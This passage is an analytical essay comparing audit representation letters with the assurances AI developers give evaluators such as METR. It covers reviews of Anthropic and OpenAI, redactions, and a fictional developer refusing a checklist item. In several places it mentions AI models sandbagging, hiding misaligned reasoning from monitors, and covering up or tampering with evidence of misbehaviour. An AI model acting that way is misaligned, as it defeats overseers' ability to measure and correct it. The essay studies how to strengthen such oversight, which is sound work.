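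Anthropic made a similar mistake when it accidentally exposed some reasoning traces to its reward function, and it overlooked the gap in its safety filters for eleven months. These examples come from companies that disclosed their errors, so they can't show how common such errors are.

### How much a signature should change the evaluator's mind

The value of a signed statement depends on how likely the developer is to notice that a claim is false, and how likely it is to correct the claim after noticing. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how these two probabilities interact.

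Suppose 10% of the claims an evaluator asks about are false, and the developer always signs the true ones. It notices a false claim with probability *n* and, having noticed, corrects it with probability *c*. It therefore signs a false claim with probability 1 − *nc*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a signed claim is false is:

0.1 × (1 − *nc*) ÷ [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *nc*)]

It may be easier to picture 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false.

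| Developer | Notices a false claim | Corrects it after noticing | False claims signed | All claims signed | Chance that a signed claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with little inquiry | 50% | 90% | 55 | 955 | 5.8% |
| Honest, with thorough inquiry | 90% | 90% | 19 | 919 | 2.1% |
| Dishonest, with thorough inquiry | 90% | 10% | 91 | 991 | 9.2% |

The honest developer that makes little inquiry nearly always tells the truth when it knows it, but its signature removes less than half of the evaluator's doubt. Perfect honesty would only lower the remaining doubt from 5.8% to 5.3%, because the developer would still miss half of the errors. More inquiry lowers it to 2.1%. An evaluator that already trusts a developer should therefore focus on getting it to look harder, as METR did in its follow-up about training pressure.

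Inquiry hardly improves the reliability of the dishonest developer's signed claims. Even if the developer noticed every error, the chance that a signed claim was false would be 9.1%, compared with the 10% the evaluator started with. Thorough inquiry may even make the developer's letter more persuasive, because its staff can truthfully describe all the searches they ran.

Only the product of *n* and *c* matters in the formula, so an honest developer that notices just 10% of its errors also ends up at 9.2%. An evaluator can't tell from the signature whether the developer is careless or deceitful, but it needs to know because carelessness calls for a better search for errors, while deceit calls for a check the developer doesn't control.

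If the evaluator examines the records itself and catches 80% of the false claims that the dishonest developer signed, the chance that a remaining claim is false falls from 9.2% to 2.0%. That is about the same as for the honest developer with thorough inquiry. This calculation generously assumes that the developer can't tamper with the records and that the errors left over are no harder to find than average.

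The chance of error rises when a conclusion depends on several claims. If an evaluator needs all ten items on METR's checklist to be true, and errors are independent, a 2.1% chance of error in each item means a 19% chance that at least one is false. At 5.8% each, the chance is 45%. These totals are probably too high, because real errors are likely to cluster: a company with poor records will get several answers wrong at once. Still, an evaluator should be wary of an argument that depends on every answer being right.

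The assumption that developers sign every true claim also overstates the value of a signature as evidence. A cautious lawyer may strike out a true statement because the company can't prove it. If the honest developer that makes little inquiry signed only 80% of its true claims, the chance that a signed claim was false would rise from 5.8% to 7.1%.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for a real developer. Anthropic got at least one checklist answer wrong at first, so a starting figure of 10% isn't absurd, but one checklist is far too little evidence for a reliable estimate.

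### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed

By 2026 METR had reason to want more than answers from developers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that AI would automate AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey was little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that the section relied substantially on evidence the public could not see.

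METR then spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examining internal data. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic supplied, which included measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

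Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index combining many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4.

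The internal data included scores for unreleased models, which make it much harder to believe that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue this. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

The data were also better than staff opinion. Employees who answered informal Slack polls estimated that the best internal model sped them up about twelvefold on average, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The employees may well have been sincere, and some may have been right about their own tasks. But an engineer who sets up an experiment in an afternoon still has to wait for the computing power to run it, and the experiment may teach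 her nothing. So even with a signed statement from every employee, an evaluator could still be far from knowing how fast the models were improving.

#### What Anthropic had told the public

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. It thought that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two".

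A gap of 0.03 would normally be trivial, but Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. An auditor would regard even a tiny difference as material if it determined whether a company had breached the terms of a loan.

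In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report. She concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

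Anthropic's public sentence in August was consistent with its own central estimate, so calling it false would be unfair. METR's later figure doesn't refute it, because that figure was for October and covered faster progress from all causes, while Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim as one about the effect of AI assistance. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which on a crude reading would put AI's own contribution in October at about 1.8 times. But a reader of the August sentence couldn't tell whether Anthropic's estimate was 1.2 or 1.97, or that the company thought it might be over the threshold. A representation letter containing the same sentence would have passed most of the checks METR used in 2025.

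#### What Anthropic redacted

Readers can check little of the November assessment. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

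The reason is believable, since a rival could use a good estimate of which training methods work. METR's work on other subjects has needed less redaction. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no other redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. The public therefore gets the least evidence on the most commercially sensitive question, and has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, because METR took no payment and kept control of its methods and conclusions.

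METR disclosed several limits on its independence. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

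The assessment was a far stronger check on representations than the 2025 questionnaire, but it still used the company's own figures. METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic for their benchmark scores. An auditor who gets a list of debtors from a client tests whether the list is accurate and complete before using it. METR could have done something similar by rerunning a few benchmarks on one or two of the unreleased models. It would then have had one less thing to take on trust, though the answer might not have changed, since METR and Anthropic's own researchers were both significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

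### Checks in order of cost

An evaluator should start with the quickest checks and do the slower ones only where a false answer would change its conclusion. The order below is approximate, and the time estimates are rough except where METR reported its own.

1. Ask whether anyone has complained, internally or to outsiders, about the subject of each important answer. This takes minutes. It mostly yields another statement from the company, but one that would be awkward to have got wrong.
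2. Ask how the developer knows. The reply should name the person who checked and what she looked at, with a number in place of any word like "negligible". This takes perhaps an hour per answer, and it was enough to correct Anthropic's statement about training pressure. It relies on the developer being honest.
3. Compare public statements with private drafts and internal reviews of the same material. A day or two of reading would show whether the company had doubts that it left out, as Anthropic did in August. The check works less well once companies expect it, because staff can stop writing their doubts down.
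4. Let employees read the answers, and give them a way to reach the evaluator without going through their managers. This costs the evaluator very little, but it should wait until the interviews are over.
5. Interview people the evaluator has chosen, one at a time, before they see the company's answers. Fifteen interviews might take two or three weeks to arrange and carry out. They are good at finding disagreements between teams and useless for errors nobody has noticed.
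6. Take a sample of training episodes and compare what the model did with what it wrote. An engineer could probably do a useful sample in a week or two. An evaluator looking for a mistake like Google's should do this before reading any traces for reassurance.
7. Search the reward code and training logs, or repeat part of the developer's own search. This could take several weeks and needs someone who can read the code. The evaluator should also find out whether AI agents can alter the logs, since METR's *Updates* include a warning from October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.
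8. Test the developer's monitoring on cases where the right answer is known. METR suggested in 2025 that Anthropic try its monitors on models deliberately trained to misbehave, or on incidents that people had already found. A monitor that has never caught a planted case is poor support for a claim that it found nothing.
9. Work inside the company with its internal data for months. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks, plus the time of Anthropic's staff. For a claim such as "not yet by a factor of 2", there may be no cheaper way to get a good answer.
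10. Train two versions of a model, one with the suspected pressure on its reasoning and one without, and compare them. Even with a small model this uses a lot of the developer's computing power and staff time, and a small model may not behave like a large one. It makes sense only when the developer admits that the pressure existed and the evaluator's conclusion depends on whether it mattered.

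## Handling refusals and contradictions, and telling readers what was taken on trust

If a check contradicts what a developer said, or the developer won't answer, the evaluator has to decide what its report can still conclude. Auditors do this by following a fixed sequence of steps in paragraphs 16 to 20 of ISA 580. METR has negotiated its own terms with each company, and those terms largely determine whether readers hear about a refusal.

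### What an auditor does with a contradiction

Suppose a finance director states in the letter that the company owns its main warehouse, but the land registry names a different owner. Under paragraph 17 (reproduced in the XRB's New Zealand edition), the auditor first has to try to resolve the conflict, perhaps by reading the purchase contract and writing to the seller. If the sale closed in the last week of the year and the registry was slow to record it, the statement was right and the conflict is resolved.

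If the conflict remains, the auditor must reconsider the managers' competence, integrity, ethical values and diligence, and decide how far any doubt affects the rest of the evidence, including spoken answers. The same managers supplied much of that evidence, and if they were careless about the warehouse, they may have been careless about the stock in it. The auditor may also revise the risk assessment and plan further tests.

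Paragraph 16 applies the same reasoning when the doubt comes from elsewhere, such as discovering that the finance director lied about her qualifications. The auditor may still decide that her letter is reliable, but has to record the concern and the reasoning in the audit file. If the risk of misrepresentation is so high that nobody could audit the company properly, the auditor may consider resigning where the law permits it. The board can try to prevent a resignation by taking corrective measures, though these may not be enough for a clean opinion.

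Satyam's auditors had two contradictory BNP Paribas balances in writing, and they added them together. An auditor following paragraph 17 would have called the bank. If the bank had confirmed its lower figure, the auditor would have had to doubt everything else Satyam's managers had supplied.

When METR asked a follow-up question about training pressure on Claude's reasoning traces, Anthropic checked and corrected its answer, which resolved a contradiction before the final report. The mistake suggested a lack of diligence rather than dishonesty, but an auditor would still ask what else the same internal miscommunication had affected, because the staff who got that answer wrong may have contributed to several others on the checklist.

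### When management won't sign

If management withholds a statement the auditor asked for, paragraph 19 requires the auditor to discuss it with management, re-evaluate management's integrity, and decide how the refusal affects the audit opinion. The discussion matters because the refusal may have an innocent reason, such as a new finance director's reluctance to vouch for the months before she arrived.

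Paragraph 20 requires the auditor to disclaim an opinion if management refuses to make the general statements, or if the auditor doubts management's integrity too much to believe them.

The rule is strict because the possible errors are pervasive, meaning they are not confined to particular items in the accounts. If management won't confirm that it has handed over all the relevant information, more testing of sales won't help much, since a missing document could concern a debt or a lawsuit. A disclaimer doesn't mean the accounts are wrong.

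Refusing a specific statement may do less harm. ISA 705, the standard on modified opinions, also allows a qualified opinion, in which the auditor accepts the accounts except for one named matter. Suppose the management of a company with $200 million in assets won't confirm that it intends to hold a $3 million bond to maturity. An error in the bond's value might be material, but it would affect only a few lines of the accounts, so a qualified opinion would probably be enough. For an investment fund that holds little except such bonds, the same refusal could lead to a disclaimer.

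Refusing to sign one specific statement can also cast doubt on the general ones. If the finance director won't sign because she already plans to sell the bond, after telling the auditor in October that she had no such plans, the auditor has to consider whether her general statements are reliable. If they aren't, the auditor must disclaim an opinion even though she signed them.

An exception written into the letter is different from a refusal. In one example from the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 580 Written representations*, management states that the accounts follow the accounting rules except for one named requirement. The auditor can then rely on the statement and deal with the admitted breach in the audit opinion.

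For an AI evaluator, the closest equivalents of the general statements are the developer's statements that the evaluator tested the right model and received all the essential information. Without them, the evaluator shouldn't draw a conclusion about overall risk. Most other refusals affect only some of the findings, and the evaluator has to work out which.

### OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

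METR was unusually open about what it took on trust in its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It listed five assumptions behind its risk assessment alongside OpenAI's unverified assurances. The table below condenses the assurances and adds columns for the other evidence METR described and for what would follow if OpenAI was wrong.

| OpenAI's assurance | What else METR had | If the assurance was false |
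|---|---|---|
| Nobody artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, which showed no sandbagging | Low scores and clean reasoning traces could both mislead |
| The abilities METR measured fit the growth in training compute, and there is no particular reason to think GPT-5's traces are harder to monitor than METR would assume | METR's own measurements, which matched its long-term trend | METR could have missed a jump in the model's ability to deceive |
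| No known evidence directly contradicts METR's core results, and OpenAI has shared any technique known to improve performance drastically | Trials of two other setups, both apparently worse than METR's own | The model could do longer tasks than METR measured |
| OpenAI does not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and people have some oversight of its security-critical work | No check that METR described | The model could have had easy chances to tamper with evidence |
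| OpenAI shared confidential information about the assumptions in METR's forecast | Only that information and METR's own reasoning | The forecast could be too low |

METR's two-column version tells readers what it assumed, but they have to search the rest of the report to learn how much each assumption mattered. This is true of the assurance about elicitation, for example. METR forecast that, at the top of its projected range, OpenAI's models would be able to complete tasks of 13 hours 25 minutes half the time by April 2026, and it used 20 hours as a conservative ceiling. By a rough calculation, an undisclosed technique that increased the length of tasks the models could complete by about half would have raised the forecast to that ceiling. METR considered even 20-hour models too weak for the catastrophes it was assessing, so its conclusion could still have held, but with less room for other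 errors.

METR had some evidence of its own on this point from its trials of other setups, but much less on whether training had taught the model to hide its reasoning. The 81 transcripts are a small sample, and they would show nothing wrong if the model had learned to hide its reasoning. METR described its evidence against sandbagging as weak and said it was less confident than it wanted to be.

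The fifth row contains only the fact that OpenAI shared something, not an assertion. Readers can't tell whether the shared material supported METR's forecast strongly or barely. METR considered the 20-hour ceiling justified after seeing it, so readers are trusting METR's judgement of a document they can't see.

The table can't show a refusal either. METR sent OpenAI the checklist on 5 November and received answers to its "most critical portions" on 10 November. The published timeline leaves out what happened to the other portions. OpenAI may have answered them later or declined to, and an auditor would treat those cases very differently.

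METR told readers more about a correction, describing both the problem and the response. On 11 November it learned that it should treat the checkpoint it was testing as final, and a day later it learned that a bug might have affected the results. The results it reported date from after that warning, except those it labelled as coming from an early checkpoint.

### What a silent exit removes

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, came out of a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response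 to their comments.

However, METR let any company leave silently, for any reason, until that company had approved non-public information for the report. Given the order of the steps, a company could apparently have read METR's private findings about its own models and then dropped out. The public would then have seen a report on only the remaining companies.

When management refuses to provide representations, the auditor learns that something may be wrong and can pass part of that warning on to shareholders by disclaiming an opinion. If an AI evaluator withdraws without telling readers, only the evaluator has the warning.

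Withdrawals can make a report misleading about an industry even if it is accurate about every company it covers. Suppose ten companies join an assessment and three of them have a serious problem. Two of those three withdraw, and so does one of the other seven, because its lawyers are nervous. The final report covers seven companies, only one of which has a serious problem. A reader may conclude that about one company in seven is in trouble, when the figure for the original group is three in ten. If the report named the three companies that left, readers would know where to look, since two of them have a problem.

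Readers who notice that a well-known developer is missing can't tell why. METR may never have invited it, it may have declined at the start, or it may have withdrawn after seeing the findings, which would be more worrying. METR did tell readers that developers could withdraw, so they at least know not to treat the four participants as a complete or random group.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR's statement that no other redaction was important to its conclusions works like a materiality threshold set by METR. METR called its decision about what was important a subjective judgement, and disclosed that the companies had removed some interesting supporting details without triggering a note. The statement covers only redactions of information that METR saw, so it doesn't cover questions a company declined to answer.

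METR acknowledged that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this influenced the exit option and its fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It stood by its conclusions, but said that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

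Letting companies withdraw silently was probably a good trade-off for a first attempt. No law obliged the four companies to take part, and a threat to publicise withdrawals might have kept some of them out. The case for silent withdrawal gets weaker with each round, because people start to rely on the results. METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026. It could publish the list of participants on the first day, so that readers would see any withdrawal without METR having to accuse anyone or the company having to explain itself.

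### OpenAI's right to approve the report

A month after the May Frontier Risk Report, METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol under more restrictive terms, which included a standard non-disclosure agreement and required OpenAI's approval to publish. The terms were nearly identical to those for its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier, so the independence METR had in the May report did not extend to its tests of single models.

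METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and would not judge METR's conclusions about risk. OpenAI's review led to no changes in those conclusions or in METR's tone. METR could also freely publish anything that depended only on public information, but it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

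METR's reasons are fairly persuasive on confidentiality. A developer will share more technical detail if it knows the detail won't leak, and a review can catch accidental disclosures. METR also wanted to try evaluation methods "without the additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship". None of these reasons requires giving the developer a say over conclusions. An agreement could let OpenAI remove a description of its training method while leaving METR free to publish that it was worried about the model.

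OpenAI's right to block also weakens METR's assurance that nothing important changed, because readers see that assurance only on reports that OpenAI approved. If OpenAI had blocked a conclusion and METR had dropped the report, there would have been no post in which to warn readers. METR probably couldn't have disclosed that OpenAI refused to answer a questionnaire item either, if OpenAI considered the refusal itself confidential. Unlike the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR's summary also doesn't set OpenAI's updated answers beside METR's assumptions.

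Anthropic's terms have changed more. METR (2025) reviewed both the redacted and unredacted versions of the company's sabotage risk report and judged the redactions justified on balance. Anthropic still had the power to veto or redact a review that METR published on 20 October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed this in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, adding that Anthropic had made no redactions and that their conclusions hadn't changed. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new arrangement for evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

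Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the new arrangement, which began to put Amodei's September proposal into practice with a team from METR.

For its November assessment of Anthropic's research speed, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table is much more useful than a one-sentence summary because readers can see which conclusions had supporting evidence removed. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. An evaluator also needs the right to report refusals, and should get it in writing before the work starts, when neither side knows which question will cause trouble.

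### Nine answers out of ten

Halden, the fictional developer, receives METR's ten-item checklist for its new model, Halden-4. It confirms nine items but declines to confirm the eighth, that the evaluator has enough access and information to roughly match the best performance Halden's own staff can get from the model.

The evaluator should first ask why Halden refused. If Halden's lawyers find "roughly match" too vague, Halden could supply its highest internal score on each kind of task instead. If the best method is a trade secret, Halden could run it on the evaluator's tasks and return the results. A developer that rejects both alternatives probably has another reason for refusing.

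After a refusal, the evaluator should also reread the nine confirmed answers. Suppose Halden explains that it has a secret way of making many copies of the model work together. That seems to contradict the second item, in which Halden confirmed that no undisclosed innovation substantially changes the model's dangerous abilities. If the evaluator can't resolve the contradiction, it has to doubt the other answers too, and may be unable to draw any conclusion about overall risk.

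In the simpler case, Halden blames the wording, won't supply its scores, and gives no reason to doubt the other nine answers. The evaluator then has to work out how much higher the model would have to score to change each conclusion. Before testing, the evaluator had set a warning threshold of 60% on a set of AI research tasks and 50% on a set of tasks about a model copying itself and surviving without human help. Halden-4 scored 45% on the first set and 4% on the second. A setup that raised both scores by half would produce 67.5%, which is above the first threshold, and 6%, which is still far below the second, so the refusal undermines the conclusion about AI research far more than the other.

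| Draft conclusion | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Halden-4 completed 45% of the AI research tasks in the evaluator's setup | Survives | It describes what happened in the test |
| Halden-4 can find and exploit a certain kind of software flaw | Survives | The evaluator saw it happen, and a better setup wouldn't remove the ability |
| No reward depended on the content of the reasoning traces | Survives | It rests on a different answer and on the evaluator's own search of the reward code |
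| Halden-4 is no better at AI research than Halden-3 | Narrows to the setup the evaluator used for both | Halden may have a method that helps only the newer model |
| Halden-4 can't copy itself and survive without human help | Narrows to "unlikely" | The score would have to rise more than twelvefold to reach the threshold |
| Halden-4 is below the threshold for AI research | Withheld | A score one-third higher would reach it |
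| Halden's models will stay below that threshold for six months | Withheld | The forecast needs a reliable starting point |

The refusal mainly weakens conclusions about what the model can't do, because a developer that hides its best methods can make the model look less capable than it is. If the evaluator has already seen a dangerous ability, that finding remains valid.

The evaluator should report the refusal in the summary, where people who read only one page will find it:

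> Halden confirmed nine of the ten statements we requested. It declined to confirm that our access was enough to roughly match its best internal performance, telling us that its lawyers considered the statement too vague. We discussed this with Halden on 30 March and 3 April and asked for its highest internal scores instead, which it also declined to provide.

For the findings that survive or narrow, the wording should tell readers how far the refusal could change the result:

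> In our setup, Halden-4 completed 45% of the AI research tasks. This is a lower bound, and we do not know how much better the model performs in Halden's own setup. We think it unlikely that Halden-4 could copy itself and survive without human help. It completed 4% of the tasks that test this, and our threshold was 50%.

The withheld conclusion needs a statement of its own, because readers may take silence for reassurance:

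> We express no conclusion on whether Halden-4 has reached our threshold for AI research. A score one-third higher than the one we measured would reach it, and Halden has not given us the information we need to rule out a score that high.

The evaluator should then list the confirmed statements that it didn't check:

> We searched the reward code ourselves. We did not test Halden's statement that none of its staff know of an unusual reason our results would be misleading. If that statement is false, our conclusion about self-copying could be wrong.

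The scores and thresholds have to be in the report, though an evaluator might prefer a shorter formula such as "except for the matter described above, we found no cause for concern". Auditors can use standard phrases because accounting rules define what the accounts are supposed to show. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. Without such claims, "no cause for concern" could mean almost anything.

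Halden may quote only the favourable findings when it releases the model. The GPT-5 system card, for example, contains OpenAI's own summary of METR's results. The agreement should therefore require Halden to include the withheld conclusion whenever it cites the evaluation, and allow the evaluator to publish a correction if Halden doesn't.

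## Who answers for a false representation

Suppose Halden confirms all ten statements on the checklist, the evaluator publishes a reassuring report, and one of the statements turns out to be false. If Halden were a listed company and the evaluator its auditor, the executives who signed could face fines or prison, and the auditor might have to pay for losses that better work would have prevented. Neither could count on avoiding liability by blaming the other. Very little of this law covers statements to an AI evaluator.

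### What the signatories risk

Most of the American law comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron collapsed. Under sections 302 and 906, chief executives and chief financial officers certify the reports their companies file. Section 303 protects the auditor directly, and the SEC implemented it by extending its Rule 13b2-2. The main British provisions are sections 418 and 501 of the Companies Act 2006.

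| Provision | Who can break it | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 13b2-2 and section 303 (US) | Officers, directors and anyone acting under their direction | Knew or should have known that misleading the auditor could make the accounts materially misleading | Civil action by the SEC; for wilful breaches, 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine |
| Section 302 (US) | Chief executive and chief finance officer | Certifies on the basis of her own knowledge | Civil action by the SEC; no criminal penalty of its own |
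| Section 906 (US) | Chief executive and chief finance officer | Knew the report did not meet the requirements | 10 years and $1 million, or 20 years and $5 million if wilful |
| Section 501 (UK) | Anyone who gives an auditor information the auditor may require | Knowing or reckless | Two years and a fine |
| Section 418 (UK) | Any director, for a false statement in the directors' report | Knowing or reckless, and failed to take reasonable steps to stop the report's approval | Two years and a fine |

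The section 906 penalties appear in FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*.

Rule 13b2-2 requires the least proof about state of mind. Congress had prohibited misleading an auditor "for the purpose of" making the accounts misleading, but the SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003), the release that adopted the rule, set a negligence standard. The release gives the example of an executive who bullies the auditor into skipping a test because he wants to hide his own embezzlement. A rule that depended on purpose might not have covered him, since he aimed to conceal a theft rather than to make the accounts misleading.

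The rule also applies to people outside the company. A customer who sends the auditor a false confirmation at an executive's request may be acting under the executive's direction, even though she doesn't work for him. Investors can't sue under the rule, so they depend on the government to enforce it.

Under section 302, the two officers publicly certify that they have told the auditors about any fraud involving management. In Britain, section 501 (*Auditor's rights to information* (2022)) covers spoken as well as written statements. It also makes it an offence to answer an auditor late without good reason, though the penalty is only a small fine.

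Section 418 covers directors who avoid finding out whether the auditor is missing information. It requires the directors' report to state that, so far as each director is aware, the auditor has all the relevant information, and that each director has taken the steps they ought to have taken to find out. A director who made no inquiries could truthfully make the first statement but not the second.

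### HealthSouth and the limits of a certificate

HealthSouth ran surgery and rehabilitation centres from Birmingham, Alabama. Between 1996 and 2002 its staff added about $2.64 billion of fictitious income to the books, according to the Shelby County Reporter's *Chelsea man convicted in HealthSouth fraud* (2005). *United States of America v. Weston L. Smith*, the US Department of Justice's charging document, describes meetings where accounting staff invented entries to close the gap between real earnings and what analysts expected. The staff knew that the auditors questioned additions to property above a certain size, so they kept each false addition below it.

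The certification requirement took effect on 30 July 2002. Two weeks later Smith, the finance chief, and Richard Scrushy, the founder and chief executive, certified a quarterly report that overstated the company's assets by more than $1 billion. Smith and 14 other former executives pleaded guilty. In June 2005 a jury in Birmingham acquitted Scrushy, the first chief executive charged under Sarbanes-Oxley, on all 36 counts.

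Five former finance chiefs testified that Scrushy was involved in the fraud. The defence blamed it on his aides, including those five, as Alabama Public Radio reported in *Scrushy found not guilty* (2005). His signature proved that he had certified the report, but prosecutors still had to prove he knew it was false, and his knowledge was also the main dispute on the fraud charges. Timothy Hoeffner, a securities lawyer quoted in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*, called the certification count just a variation on the basic fraud charge.

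Lawyers disagreed about what the verdict meant. In the Los Angeles Times' *Hometown Victory for Scrushy* (2005), John Coffee of Columbia University attributed it largely to a sympathetic local jury, while Charna Sherman, a white-collar lawyer, thought it showed that the act was too weak. One verdict can't settle this, and another jury had convicted WorldCom's chief executive earlier that year even though he too claimed ignorance. But if signing a false certificate is a crime only when the signatory knows it is false, the certificate doesn't help prosecutors much in a case about what she knew. Sub-certification may even help the defence, since a chief executive can produce forty signed forms to show why she believed the accounts.

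Scrushy did worse in civil cases, where a claimant generally only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. He settled the SEC's claims for $81 million in 2007, and a court found him liable for $2.88 billion in 2009, according to JURIST's *Former HealthSouth CEO found liable for $2.88 billion* (2009).

Hannibal Crumpler was the only executive a jury convicted over the HealthSouth accounting fraud, and one of the two counts was making false statements to auditors. He had left HealthSouth to become finance chief of Source Medical Solutions, a company that HealthSouth had started and still supported. According to CFO magazine, he sent HealthSouth's auditors a letter that overstated Source Medical's debt to HealthSouth by $20 million. He received an eight-year sentence.

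Crumpler's letter was close to a false external confirmation. It concerned a debt of the company whose finances he ran, so prosecutors could compare his figure with the true one and had a good argument that he knew his was wrong. Scrushy, by contrast, had certified the accounts of a company with about 1,600 locations. The trials had different judges, juries and evidence, so the comparison proves little by itself. Still, it supports asking a developer for specific statements from the people closest to the facts, such as a count of reasoning traces from the engineer who searched the reward code.

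British prosecutors have made little use of sections 499 to 501. The ICAEW opinion piece *Tougher action must be taken against those who mislead auditors* describes successful enforcement as practically dead and contrasts this with the SEC's active pursuit of such cases. It attributes the lack of enforcement to low penalties and is somewhat sympathetic to the view that representation letters are too vague to support a prosecution.

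The author also objects that prosecutors can't use a person's answers to an auditor as evidence against her, except in a case under section 501. He calls this a "get out of jail free" card. That seems overstated, because the exception covers the offence of lying to the auditor. The rule does stop prosecutors from using the answers to prove a larger fraud, but without this kind of protection, a law that forces people to answer would also force them to incriminate themselves. Legislators would face the same choice if an AI law compelled developers' staff to answer evaluators.

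### When the auditor pays for management's lie

English judges once let auditors rely heavily on what managers told them. At the Kingston Cotton Mill, a spinning company, the manager overstated the stock of cotton and yarn for years, and the company paid dividends out of profits it had never made. The auditors had taken the stock figure from a summary he had signed, and the balance sheet described it "as per manager's certificate".

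In 1896 the Court of Appeal decided that the auditors were not liable. Lord Justice Lopes described an auditor as a watchdog, not a bloodhound, and said he may trust the company's established officers if he takes reasonable care and nothing arouses suspicion. The auditors could have exposed the fraud by adding purchases to the opening stock and subtracting sales, but the court didn't think reasonable care required this calculation when they had no reason to doubt the manager. About forty years later, Price, Waterhouse relied on similar certificates at McKesson & Robbins.

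AssetCo, a British company whose subsidiaries maintained fire engines, sued its auditor, Grant Thornton, over the audits for 2009 and 2010. In *Assetco Plc v Grant Thornton UK LLP*, the trial judge, Bryan (2019), recorded that both sides agreed the senior managers had been fundamentally dishonest. They had lied to the auditors and given them fabricated evidence. According to ICLR's law report, *Assetco plc v Grant Thornton UK llp* (2019), management also provided a representation letter each year stating that it had disclosed all relevant information and any fraud it knew of.

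New managers took over in 2011. They settled £121 million of liabilities for £5 million and claimed about £31 million from Grant Thornton for losses in the two years before the truth came out. The company could recover money even though the auditor had believed AssetCo's own executives. Hailsham Chambers' *AssetCo Plc v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2020) explains that the Court of Appeal allowed this because an audit exists mainly so that shareholders and non-executive directors can call senior managers to account. The negligent audits took that opportunity away, and AssetCo kept putting money into failing subsidiaries.

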